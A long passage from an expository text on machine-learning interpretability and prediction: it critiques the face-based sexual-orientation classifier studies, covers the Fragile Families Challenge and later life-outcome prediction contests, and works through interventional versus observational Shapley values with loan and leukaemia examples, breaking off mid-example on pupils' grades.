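The claim that the classifier can tell these photographs apart answers the interpretability question, and tests on held-out photographs are the right evidence for it. The claim that it succeeds because gay and straight people have different facial structures is an explanation, and needs evidence about how the photographs came to differ. The claim that the result supports a theory of hormones is theory-building, and needs both a correct explanation and evidence against other causes of the same facial difference.

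An anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski put online did not reproduce their score. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that the analysts shuffled the records, repeated the published selection procedure, and got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked their work. A result so close to chance could mean that the original study was flawed, but the analysts could also have mismatched the faces and labels when they shuffled the records. The general finding does not depend on this one dataset, because Leuner and a later researcher also classified photographs at rates above chance.

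### Bone, make-up or camera angle?

Wang and Kosinski's main evidence for facial structure came from another classifier, which received only the positions of points on the outline of the face, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. With five photographs per person, it scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. People cannot easily change this outline, so Wang and Kosinski thought grooming an unlikely explanation. In their note, they add that VGG-Face had learned to recognise people across pictures, which should teach it to ignore whatever changes between them. They also point to heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence the classifier, which showed that it relied on the face instead of the background.

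A heat map is evidence about the model. It can show that the chin affects the model's prediction, but the same area would light up whether the model was using a wide jaw, a beard or a low camera angle.

For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, looking for differences in how people present themselves. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Men attracted only to women were 35 per cent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 the difference was 75 per cent. Men attracted only to women were also 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors, which offers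 a simple explanation for straight men's darker faces in the photographs, a difference Wang and Kosinski had suggested was due to testosterone.

The survey answers also distinguished lesbians from straight women almost as accurately as the classifier did. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, the researchers guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. They were right 63 per cent of the time. With six more questions, including ones about lipstick, hair length and glasses, they were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the classifier using one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51 per cent of the time.

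This shows that presentation could account for the classifier's score on women, but not that it does, because two different sets of clues can produce the same score. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, on whom the classifier did better.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed camera angle as the explanation for differences in the outline of the face. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead. Wang and Kosinski had published composite faces, made by averaging the pictures that the classifier was surest about. The nostrils in these composites were more visible on straight men than on gay men, and on lesbians than on straight women, as one would expect if straight men tended to hold the camera low and straight women high. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, on the numbers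 that VGG-Face produces. A simple classifier using only these numbers could tell a smile from a neutral expression 92 per cent of the time, and could pick out the faces turned to the right without a mistake in 576 pictures. The network evidently retains information about pose and expression, which Wang and Kosinski had hoped it would discard.

### Leuner's tests

Leuner collected 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, of people from many countries, and repeated both experiments.

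| AUC | Wang and Kosinski, men | Wang and Kosinski, women | Leuner, men | Leuner, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Whole face, three photographs | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Positions of facial points, several photographs | 0.85 (five) | 0.70 (five) | 0.68 (three) | 0.81 (three) |

Leuner's classifiers could also predict sexual orientation, but they did better on women, whereas Wang and Kosinski's did better on men. The outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part in the original study, but among the least informative in the replication, where the eyes were the most informative. This weakens the argument that rested on the outline, but it doesn't rule out a common difference in facial structure, because the two samples differed in age, ethnicity and nationality.

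Leuner then tested the rival explanations one at a time. When Leuner selected men so that exactly half of each group had facial hair, the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. It was also 0.67 when half of each group wore glasses. Neither feature alone can explain the result for men. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, at 0.16 or less. But Leuner had already excluded every picture in which the head tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, so this test left out the most extreme camera angles.

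Another test used six photographs of Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell. Each had posed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay, changing glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle. All three of Leuner's models gave the same label to both pictures of each person. Leuner calls the models "invariant" to such changes, but three people are too few to support that claim. The probability could also have changed a lot without changing the label, as long as it stayed on the same side of 0.5. The pictures in each pair also had similar lighting and backgrounds.

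In the most revealing test, Leuner reduced each picture to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, in which nobody could make out a nose or a jaw. A classifier trained on these grids scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women from one picture, about the same as the one that used the facial points (0.62 and 0.72). Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, found that the average brightness of each of the three colour channels was enough to beat chance, as was a thin border of background with the face masked out. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

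The results from the blurred pictures may reflect which websites the photographs came from, rather than differences in how gay and straight people light or edit them. In Leuner's data, all the straight people came from one dating site, while about nine in ten of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two others, one for gay men and one for lesbians. Leuner notes that sites may compress images in different ways. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the website. Gelman and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate the users of two *straight* dating sites for comparison. If it did nearly as well, a high score on gay and straight users would not be evidence of a biological difference.

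How people present themselves and take their pictures clearly carries some of the information about sexual orientation, and nobody has measured how much facial structure would carry with those differences removed. Kosinski and Wang accept in their note that grooming differs between gay and straight people, but maintain that face shape differs too. Leuner seems right to leave the question open.

### The hormone theory

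According to the prenatal hormone theory, male fetuses exposed to unusually low levels of androgens, and female fetuses exposed to unusually high levels, are more likely to grow up attracted to their own sex. Androgens also influence the growth of the face, so the theory predicts that gay men tend to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and that lesbians tend to have wider jaws, shorter noses and smaller foreheads than straight women. Wang and Kosinski reported this pattern, and wrote in an early version of their paper that it gave the theory "strong support".

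Calling Bullshit replies that the study was a weak test of the hormone theory. If the faces had not differed, the theory's supporters could have blamed the photographs or said that the hormones mostly affect behaviour. Even a real difference in bone structure would not show that hormones caused it. The same genes might influence both faces and attraction, people's faces might affect how others treat them as they grow up, or the groups might differ in diet and exercise. Calling Bullshit recommends measuring heads in three dimensions before arguing about causes. It also warns against reading much into the composite faces, because they average the pictures that the classifier was most confident about and so exaggerate the differences between ordinary members of the groups.

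Kosinski and Wang now write that agreement with the theory "does not prove that theory" and that they never designed the study to test it. They say the agreement instead supports the validity of their findings. That argument is legitimate if the theory has good independent evidence, but it would be circular to then count the classifier as evidence for the theory.

Gelman and his colleagues trace the problem to measurement. "Gaydar", the supposed ability to recognise gay people on sight, began as a way for members of a minority to find each other through signals that outsiders would miss. People on a dating site choose pictures to appeal to the partners they want. A study that treats these pictures as neutral measurements of faces makes what people chose to communicate look like a fixed trait. Gelman and his colleagues find the classification results interesting and do not reject them.

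Most of these objections don't undermine Wang and Kosinski's warning about privacy. They argue that even a classifier that relied entirely on grooming could expose people, many of whom make grooming choices without thinking. Dawei Wang agrees, and adds that blurring or masking a picture gives little protection. The warning depends only on the answer to the interpretability question, but that answer is incomplete. The men in the dating sample were openly looking for men. Wang and Kosinski's outside test used about 900 Facebook pictures of men who said they were interested in men and had "liked" at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay". Neither sample shows how well the classifier would work on people who hide their orientation, who have the most to lose from it.

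### The charge of physiognomy, and later studies

Physiognomy is the practice of reading character from the body, especially the face. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) accuse a series of machine-learning studies of reviving it. They note that physiognomists helped justify slavery and forced sterilisation. They also object that researchers treat a classifier's accuracy as confirmation of an untested biological hypothesis. Radford and Joseph likewise cite Wang and Kosinski as an example of misguided intuitions about sexuality leading to incorrect claims about biology.

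Kosinski has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), he said that such research is about facial *images*, which include self-presentation, image quality and the position of the head. He thereby conceded much of what the critics said about the explanation. In his note with Wang, he instead defends the physiognomists' central claim, that the face displays character to some extent, as supported by modern science. The charge of physiognomy is fair against this second position unless somebody can separate the effects of the face from those of the picture, but it has less force against the bare finding that a classifier can sort photographs.

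Personality research has the same problem. Andrews and colleagues discuss a study by Kachur and others, whose volunteers filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and uploaded photos of themselves. A neural network learned to predict the answers from the photos, and Kachur and colleagues took this as a sign of a possible biological basis. The predictions show that the photos contain clues to how people describe themselves, but those clues may not be biological, since an outgoing person could simply choose a livelier picture.

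A study of politics by Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) addressed this objection. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions, controlling for head position and self-presentation. After adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity, they found a correlation of 0.22 between an algorithm's predictions and the participants' political views. The correlation for human raters was 0.21, so the machine's supposed advantage over people had almost disappeared. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. This is much better evidence than dating profiles that something in the face itself is informative, though it does not show whether the cause is genes, body weight or way of life.

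*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to estimate the Big Five from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 business-school graduates, and found that the estimates predicted pay and seniority. This helps answer the interpretability question, because the scores predict outcomes that were not used to produce them. It is less clear that personality connects the photographs to pay. Employers also see these pictures, and may favour people who look confident in them, whatever their character. Similarly, defendants' appearance may sway judges, whose decisions another study predicted from photographs. Well-paid people can also afford better photographers. Researchers could separate these explanations with personality questionnaires, photographs taken before the graduates' careers began, and data from employers who hired without seeing a picture.

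## The Fragile Families Challenge: what poor predictions can teach

The pneumonia models and the dating-site classifier predicted well enough that people argued about why. In 2017, a group of social scientists led from Princeton gave hundreds of researchers an unusually detailed record of American childhoods and asked them to predict how the children and their families were faring when the children were 15. Nobody's predictions were very accurate. Radford and Joseph's interpretability question includes how well a model learned, which is hard to judge from a poor score alone because the score does not show how well anyone could have done.

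### The contest

The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Interviewers questioned the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By age 9, they were interviewing the mother, father, teacher and child, and testing the child's vocabulary and reading at home. Social scientists had chosen the questions because they thought the answers mattered, and by 2020 the study had led to more than 750 journal articles. Radford and Joseph cite it as an example of good data selection because theories of sampling and measurement shaped the study.

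*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how the contest worked. Other researchers did not yet have access to the answers from age 15 when planning began, so the organisers could withhold some of them. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and six outcomes at age 15 for half the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. Teams could check their progress on some of these families during the contest, but the organisers scored the rest, the held-out data, only at the end. The task was easier than real forecasting, in which nobody has future outcomes to learn from.

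Because 160 teams submitted valid predictions, it is hard to blame the low scores on one researcher's methods. Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, adds that if the teams had worked separately, journals would probably never have published their failures.

| Outcome at age 15 | What the survey recorded | Best R² on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | The household's trouble affording food, housing and bills | about 0.2 |
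| Grade point average | The child's own report of grades in four subjects, from 1 to 4 | 0.19 |
| Grit | The child's perseverance | about 0.05 |
| Eviction | Whether the household lost its home | about 0.05 |
| Layoff | Whether the child's main caregiver lost a job | about 0.05 |
| Job training | Whether the main caregiver took part in any | about 0.05 |

### What a score of 0.2 means

The measure in the last column compares a model's errors with those of somebody who guesses the average every time:

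R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The sums run over the held-out families. For family i, yᵢ is the actual outcome and ŷᵢ is the predicted one, while ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting ȳ for every family scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

R² is based on squared errors, so it can make a small improvement look larger than it is. With an R² of 0.19, the squared error is 81 per cent of what guessing the average would give. The typical error is the square root of that, or 90 per cent. If guessing the average missed children's grades by 0.70 points, the best model would miss them by 0.63. An R² of 0.05 shrinks the typical error by less than 3 per cent. These small gains came from fairly sophisticated models. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2019) describes how one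 team won on three outcomes by combining a regularised linear model with two methods that each use many decision trees.

Other measures, such as accuracy, can completely hide such a failure. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that about 6 per cent of the training families had experienced eviction. A program that predicted "no eviction" for everyone would be right about 94 per cent of the time, but its R² would be −0.06, slightly worse than if it had given every family a 6 per cent chance of eviction.

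Guessing the average is a very weak baseline, so the organisers added a stronger one. An expert picked four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome or a close equivalent at age 9. A standard regression on these four did only slightly worse than the best submission and better than many others. Salganik and colleagues therefore advise governments to compare any complex model with a simple one, and with human experts, before they pay for it.

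The choice of baseline can also make a model seem to have learned more than it has. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) compared elaborate models with regressions on a single automatically chosen feature. For the child's height at 15, the elaborate model scored 0.62 and the regression, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33. This was one of the largest gaps they found. The regression also reached 0.62 when they added the child's height at 9 relative to others of the same age, so the elaborate model's advantage reflected only the tendency of tall children to become tall teenagers.

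Comparing a model with a baseline shows how much the model improves prediction, but not how much improvement was possible. Suppose half of all families have a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other half a 10 per cent risk, and that nothing else about them affects it. A program that assigned every family its exact risk would have an R² of 0.03, because even in the high-risk half nine families in ten keep their homes. The program would still be useful, because a charity that could afford to help half the families would reach five out of every six who were heading for eviction. The contest provided no estimate of the best possible score, so the Challenge's 0.05 for eviction could be close to it or far below it.

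### Why the predictions failed

The predictions may have been poor because the survey left out things that matter or measured them badly. There may have been too few families to learn from, or the methods may have been unsuitable. Or chance may play a large part in what happens to people between the ages of 9 and 15. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, also points to the many gaps in the records, some of which arose because families dropped out or declined to answer.

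Salganik and colleagues found that even the two most different submissions for an outcome were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining submissions hardly improved the predictions. So probably no approach in the contest was much better suited to the task than the others, though they could all have shared a weakness.

The teams also made their largest errors on the same families. When models can't distinguish between families, they predict something near the average for everyone, so they all miss badly on children with very high or very low grades. Garip asks whether the surveys lack something essential to those families in particular, which is possible, but the errors would overlap even if they didn't.

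Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, approached the problem by splitting the error in two. Imagine a group of children whose records match on every variable. An algorithm must give them all the same prediction, and the best choice is the group's average outcome. The expected squared error is then

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[V(Y|X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y|X))²]

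Here Y is the outcome, X the list of features and f̂(X) the prediction. E(Y|X) is the average outcome among people with the same features, and V(Y|X) is the variance of their outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues call the first term on the right *irreducible error* and the second *learning error*.

Suppose four children have identical records and grade averages of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the model predicts 3.2 for each. Their true average is 3, so the irreducible error is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04. These add up to 0.54, the mean of the model's four squared errors. The sum is exact because the children's differences from their own average cancel out. A perfect algorithm would remove the 0.04 but leave the 0.5. Lowering the 0.5 would require changing the task, for example by adding a survey question that the four children would answer differently.

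Learning error is likely to be large too. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a linear model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from the contest's 2,121 training families. The effect of collecting more data therefore depends on the kind of data. Adding families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because there would be more to learn from the same number of families.

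### Forty families

To find out what the irreducible part consists of, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the study's families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer in each case did not know the grades or the prediction.

Charles attended an online school and usually did well, working in the dining room under his parents' supervision. In the term that the survey happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered. Bella's father died unexpectedly after the interviews at age 9. Her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out.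 A survey that stopped at age 9 could not have recorded Charles's move to the basement or the death of Bella's father.

Other information existed by then but never reached the data. When Lola was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents lent their address so that she could attend a better school. She reported a GPA of 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights, being kicked out of the house, and a mother who ignored her when she needed help. A child whose mother was merely distant would have the same survey answer, so an algorithm could not use this question to distinguish the two. Hennessey's GPA was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

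These stories are good evidence that the data lacked things that matter in children's lives, but weaker evidence about what caused the errors, since other children lose a parent and keep their grades. Folk theories start in a similar way, because somebody in any family can probably remember an event that seems to explain a surprising result. Keeping the grades from the interviewer reduces this danger, but the families still knew how things had turned out. Lundberg and colleagues write only that the events "may have" caused the outcomes, and they did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

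The interviews also cannot show how much of the total error was irreducible. There are so many variables that practically every child's record is unique, so there are no groups of children with identical records whose grades one could compare.

### What follows about lives, and about social science

Salganik and colleagues found it paradoxical that researchers had claimed, in hundreds of articles, to gain understanding from data that could not predict these outcomes. They offered three possible resolutions. The first is that social scientists understand the life course rather badly, if understanding is measured by the ability to predict. The second is that prediction is the wrong measure, because understanding can also come from describing groups and finding causes. The third is that existing knowledge is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives should be hard to predict.

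Garip prefers the second option, and a simple calculation supports her. Suppose tutoring raises a child's grade average by 0.2 points, a random half of all children receive it, and grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. Knowing who had a tutor would add only 0.02 to R², but a randomised trial with enough children could still establish the effect, which would be useful to a school. Researchers can therefore understand causes well and still predict individual outcomes poorly. Poor predictions do count against anyone who claims to know which particular child will fail. The third option also has some merit, since Bella's and Charles's stories suggest what such a theory would have to cover.

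It is more doubtful that the Challenge revealed a limit on prediction itself. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) interprets the results as evidence of structural constraints and argues that six years of unobserved shocks limit how accurate any prediction can be. That may be true, but the contest measured only how accurately 160 teams could predict outcomes using one survey. Salganik and colleagues limit their finding to the six outcomes, the variables and the families in the study. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

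### More outcomes, more people and newer models

A larger study, which addressed the objection that six outcomes are too few, also found that most outcomes were hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues, who include Salganik, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a regression on one feature was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's weight (R² of 0.56), household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63). Lundberg and colleagues had expected such exceptions where an outcome's earlier value is a good guide to its later one, and a single feature predicted income just as well as the elaborate models. All these results come from one survey,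 however, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods.

Dutch researchers then ran a contest that addressed two of the remaining objections, too few people and no known ceiling. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report that 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models learned from a survey in which 987 people had known outcomes, others from government registers with about four million. The measure was F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall R (the share of actual new parents whom the model found):

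F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Part of the difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model kept a small lead after the researchers corrected for this. It also made smaller errors when they tested both models on the same people. The survey's main advantage was a question about whether people intended to have children. When the researchers retrained two survey models without it, both scores dropped substantially. Removing the suspected cause and measuring the effect answered the second question more clearly than the Challenge could.

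In this contest too, how good the best survey model looks depends heavily on the baseline. It scored three times as high as a regression on age, gender, education, partnership and existing children (0.25), but only 19 per cent higher than a regression on stated intentions (0.64). Most of the submitted models failed to beat the regression on intentions.

Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the ceiling on prediction. In their artificial population, whether someone had a child depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and luck in conceiving, carrying a pregnancy to term and contraception. A model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions reached an F1 of between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. This luck therefore explains only part of the gap between the best models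 and a perfect score. The true ceiling is probably lower, because real people change their minds, separate and lose jobs. However, some of what counts as luck in the simulation may depend on genes or health that researchers could one day measure.

Size alone did not close the gap, as the register model improved little once it had about 100,000 people to learn from. Two newer methods each scored 0.57 on the Dutch registers, against 0.59 for the winning combination of decision trees. One was life2vec, a neural network that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence. In earlier work with registers covering six million Danes, such sequences helped it to predict deaths and other outcomes. The other was a language model trained further on life histories written out as text. Unlike in the Challenge, the best model did far better than a simple regression, which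 scored only 0.19 on the registers using age, gender, education, partnership and existing children. The simulation suggests that predictions could still improve.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's life up to some point, the model correctly predicted the next recorded event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for a method based on decision trees. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the other method. This is real progress on timing, but the task differs from the Challenge's. The next event may be only months away, and some events are nearly certain given earlier ones, as when the end of military service follows its start. The life histories that the model generated also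 reproduced the pay gap between men and women and the career setbacks that women face after becoming mothers. Sociologists had already documented both, so this is evidence that the model learned real patterns, but it is not new theory.

Language models may help more by using information that questionnaires miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* describes predictions from essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958. An essay might have conveyed more about Hennessey's home than a choice between four boxes. The study cautions that prediction alone does not show why the essays are informative. A direct comparison with 2017 would require using the new methods to predict the same six outcomes, six years ahead, for the same held-out families.

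## Loans, leukaemia genes and school grades: feature importance for the model and for the world

A bank that predicts which borrowers will default and a biologist who predicts which leukaemias will respond to a drug may both ask which features matter most. The bank may have to give a rejected applicant a reason, and the biologist has to choose genes to test in the laboratory. Both can run the same software on their models to get a ranked list of features, but the bank needs a list that is correct about its model, while the biologist needs one that is correct about leukaemia.

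The usual software calculates *Shapley values*, the numbers shown in the SHAP displays that split a building's risk of heating failure into contributions from each feature. There are at least two ways to calculate them. The two give the same values when the features are independent of each other, but features rarely are, and researchers still dispute which method to use when they aren't.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

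The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In machine learning, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

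φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known in addition to those in S. The first bracket weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features become known one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature i makes over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half.

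Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The attributions must add up to the whole payoff. Two features that always make the same difference must get the same attribution, and a feature that never makes a difference must get zero. When two games are added together, each feature's attribution in the combined game must equal the sum of its attributions in the two games. These conditions don't determine v. A model needs a value for every feature to produce an output, so somebody has to decide what to substitute for the unknown ones.

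The *interventional* version fills in the unknown features with values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are, which breaks any link between the two. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes this version as the most common choice. The *observational* version keeps the link by filling in only values that occur together with the known ones. Many papers call these versions marginal and conditional, respectively.

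| Version | Expected output when only the features in S are known |
|---|---|
| Interventional | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn without regard to x_S |
| Observational | v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

For example, the model f = 2x₁ is given two features, x₁ and x₂, but uses only the first. Both features are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case to explain, both features equal 1, so the model's output is 2. Its average output is 0, which leaves 2 points to divide between the features.

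| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Because of the correlation, cases with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8, which gives an expected output of 1.6. The interventional version ignores the correlation, so the average x₁ and the expected output both stay at 0.

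If x₁ becomes known first, it raises the expected output by 2 in both versions. If it becomes known second, it adds 2 − 0 = 2 in the interventional version but only 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 in the observational one. The averages over the two orders are

Interventional: φ₁ = ½(2 + 2) = 2, φ₂ = ½(0 + 0) = 0

Observational: φ₁ = ½(2 + 0.4) = 1.2, φ₂ = ½(1.6 + 0) = 0.8

Both pairs add up to 2, as they must, but the observational version gives 40 per cent of the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

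### Unused features and impossible cases

The 0.8 is calculated correctly and is consistent with Shapley's rule about features that make no difference. Knowing x₂ helps predict the model's output, so x₂ does make a difference in this game. The only mistake would be to conclude that the output would change if x₂ changed and x₁ stayed the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in real data. Using data from 25,535 participants in an American health survey, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then calculated attributions for these four features and for body mass index, which the model had never received. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with the other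 features. Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational version could help check for bias, since a lender may leave out a sensitive feature while its model relies on proxies for it. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find these proxies.

The drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on cases that hardly ever occur. To find the expected output when only x₁ = 1 is known, it draws x₂ from its full range, and about 16 per cent of the draws fall below −1. Among real cases with x₁ = 1, only about one in 740 has an x₂ that low. This does no harm in the example, because the model ignores x₂. But if a neural network were trained on such data, its training set would contain almost no cases like these, and its outputs for them could be badly wrong without affecting its test score. Those outputs would still count towards the attributions.

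Now suppose the correlation is perfect, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions on any data from the same source, including held-out data. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the interventional attributions are 2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 2 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the third. The observational attributions are 1 and 1 for all three. The interventional attributions therefore show which formula training happened to produce, while the observational ones show that either feature would have been enough to make the prediction. Chen and colleagues call interventional attributions "true to the model" and observational ones "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

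### Loan applicants

Their first application concerned a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the online lender LendingClub, and ranked the features for each applicant by each version of the Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each change. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

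This result was close to certain in advance. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional attribution is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is also exactly how much the output falls when feature i moves to its average, so no other order of changing the features can lower the log-odds faster. In the worked example, a person who changed x₂ because of its observational attribution of 0.8 would gain nothing. The experiment illustrates what the interventional version measures more than it tests that version, but an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs that quantity.

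The experiment also measured only the score, and an applicant whose predicted risk falls is not necessarily more likely to repay. Few people can change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Someone who pays off a loan early, for example, changes both their debts and their savings.

With a nonlinear model, even the interventional attributions may not show an applicant what to change. Consider the model x₁x₂, where the features are independent and average 0, and again take x₁ = x₂ = 1. Neither feature alone changes the expected output, but together they raise it by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. The model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has the same attributions, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers its output by only 0.5, compared with 1 for x₁x₂. Chen and colleagues studied only linear models and left open whether their findings extend to others.

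### Leukaemia genes

For their second application, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, to test which version was better at finding the genes that determine the response to a drug. Nobody knows the full list of such genes for a real drug, so they simulated the response. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, added up their activity for each patient, and added random noise, which made those 40 genes causes of the response by construction.

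They trained a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on these data. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. A random ranking would average one causal gene in every 25. The observational and interventional Shapley values both did better, and the observational ranking found more of the causal genes at every point in the list.

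The difference arises because the lasso tends to drop correlated features, as Radford and Joseph warned. If it drops a causal gene and keeps another gene correlated with it, the causal gene's interventional attribution is zero. Observational attribution gives the dropped gene part of the credit, which moves it up the list.

Changing the model can have much the same effect as using the observational version. An elastic net has a second penalty, which makes correlated features share the weight. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, the interventional version also found more of the causal genes, and they judged the two approaches about equally effective. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the observational calculation for the lasso took six hours on a laptop. A researcher can therefore be "true to the data" without the observational version by choosing a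 model that does not discard correlated features.

The simulation was also an easier test for both methods than a real study would be. It used real gene activity, but the drug response was a sum in which every causal gene had the same weight. No unmeasured factor influenced both the genes and the response, and the response did not change any gene's activity. In a real study, either kind of influence could be present and make a gene rank highly without being a cause.

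Even in the simulation, the observational version must give credit to non-causal genes that are correlated with causal ones, as well as to causal genes that the lasso dropped. If x₁ in the worked example is a causal gene and x₂ is not, x₂ still receives 0.8 of the 2 points. That is acceptable in a shortlist for laboratory tests, where missing a causal gene may be worse than testing a non-causal one, but it would be misleading in a list of causes.

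### A slope and a network's weights

Chen and colleagues start with a model and ask which attribution suits the user, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues start with a question about the world and work out how a model could help answer it. In their example, an imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematical skills. She has real data on 395 pupils from two Portuguese state schools, collected in 2005 and 2006, with grades from 0 to 20 and information such as age, family and study time.

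Laura first fits a linear model with a single feature, the grade in Portuguese, x_p:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 (x_p − 12.55)

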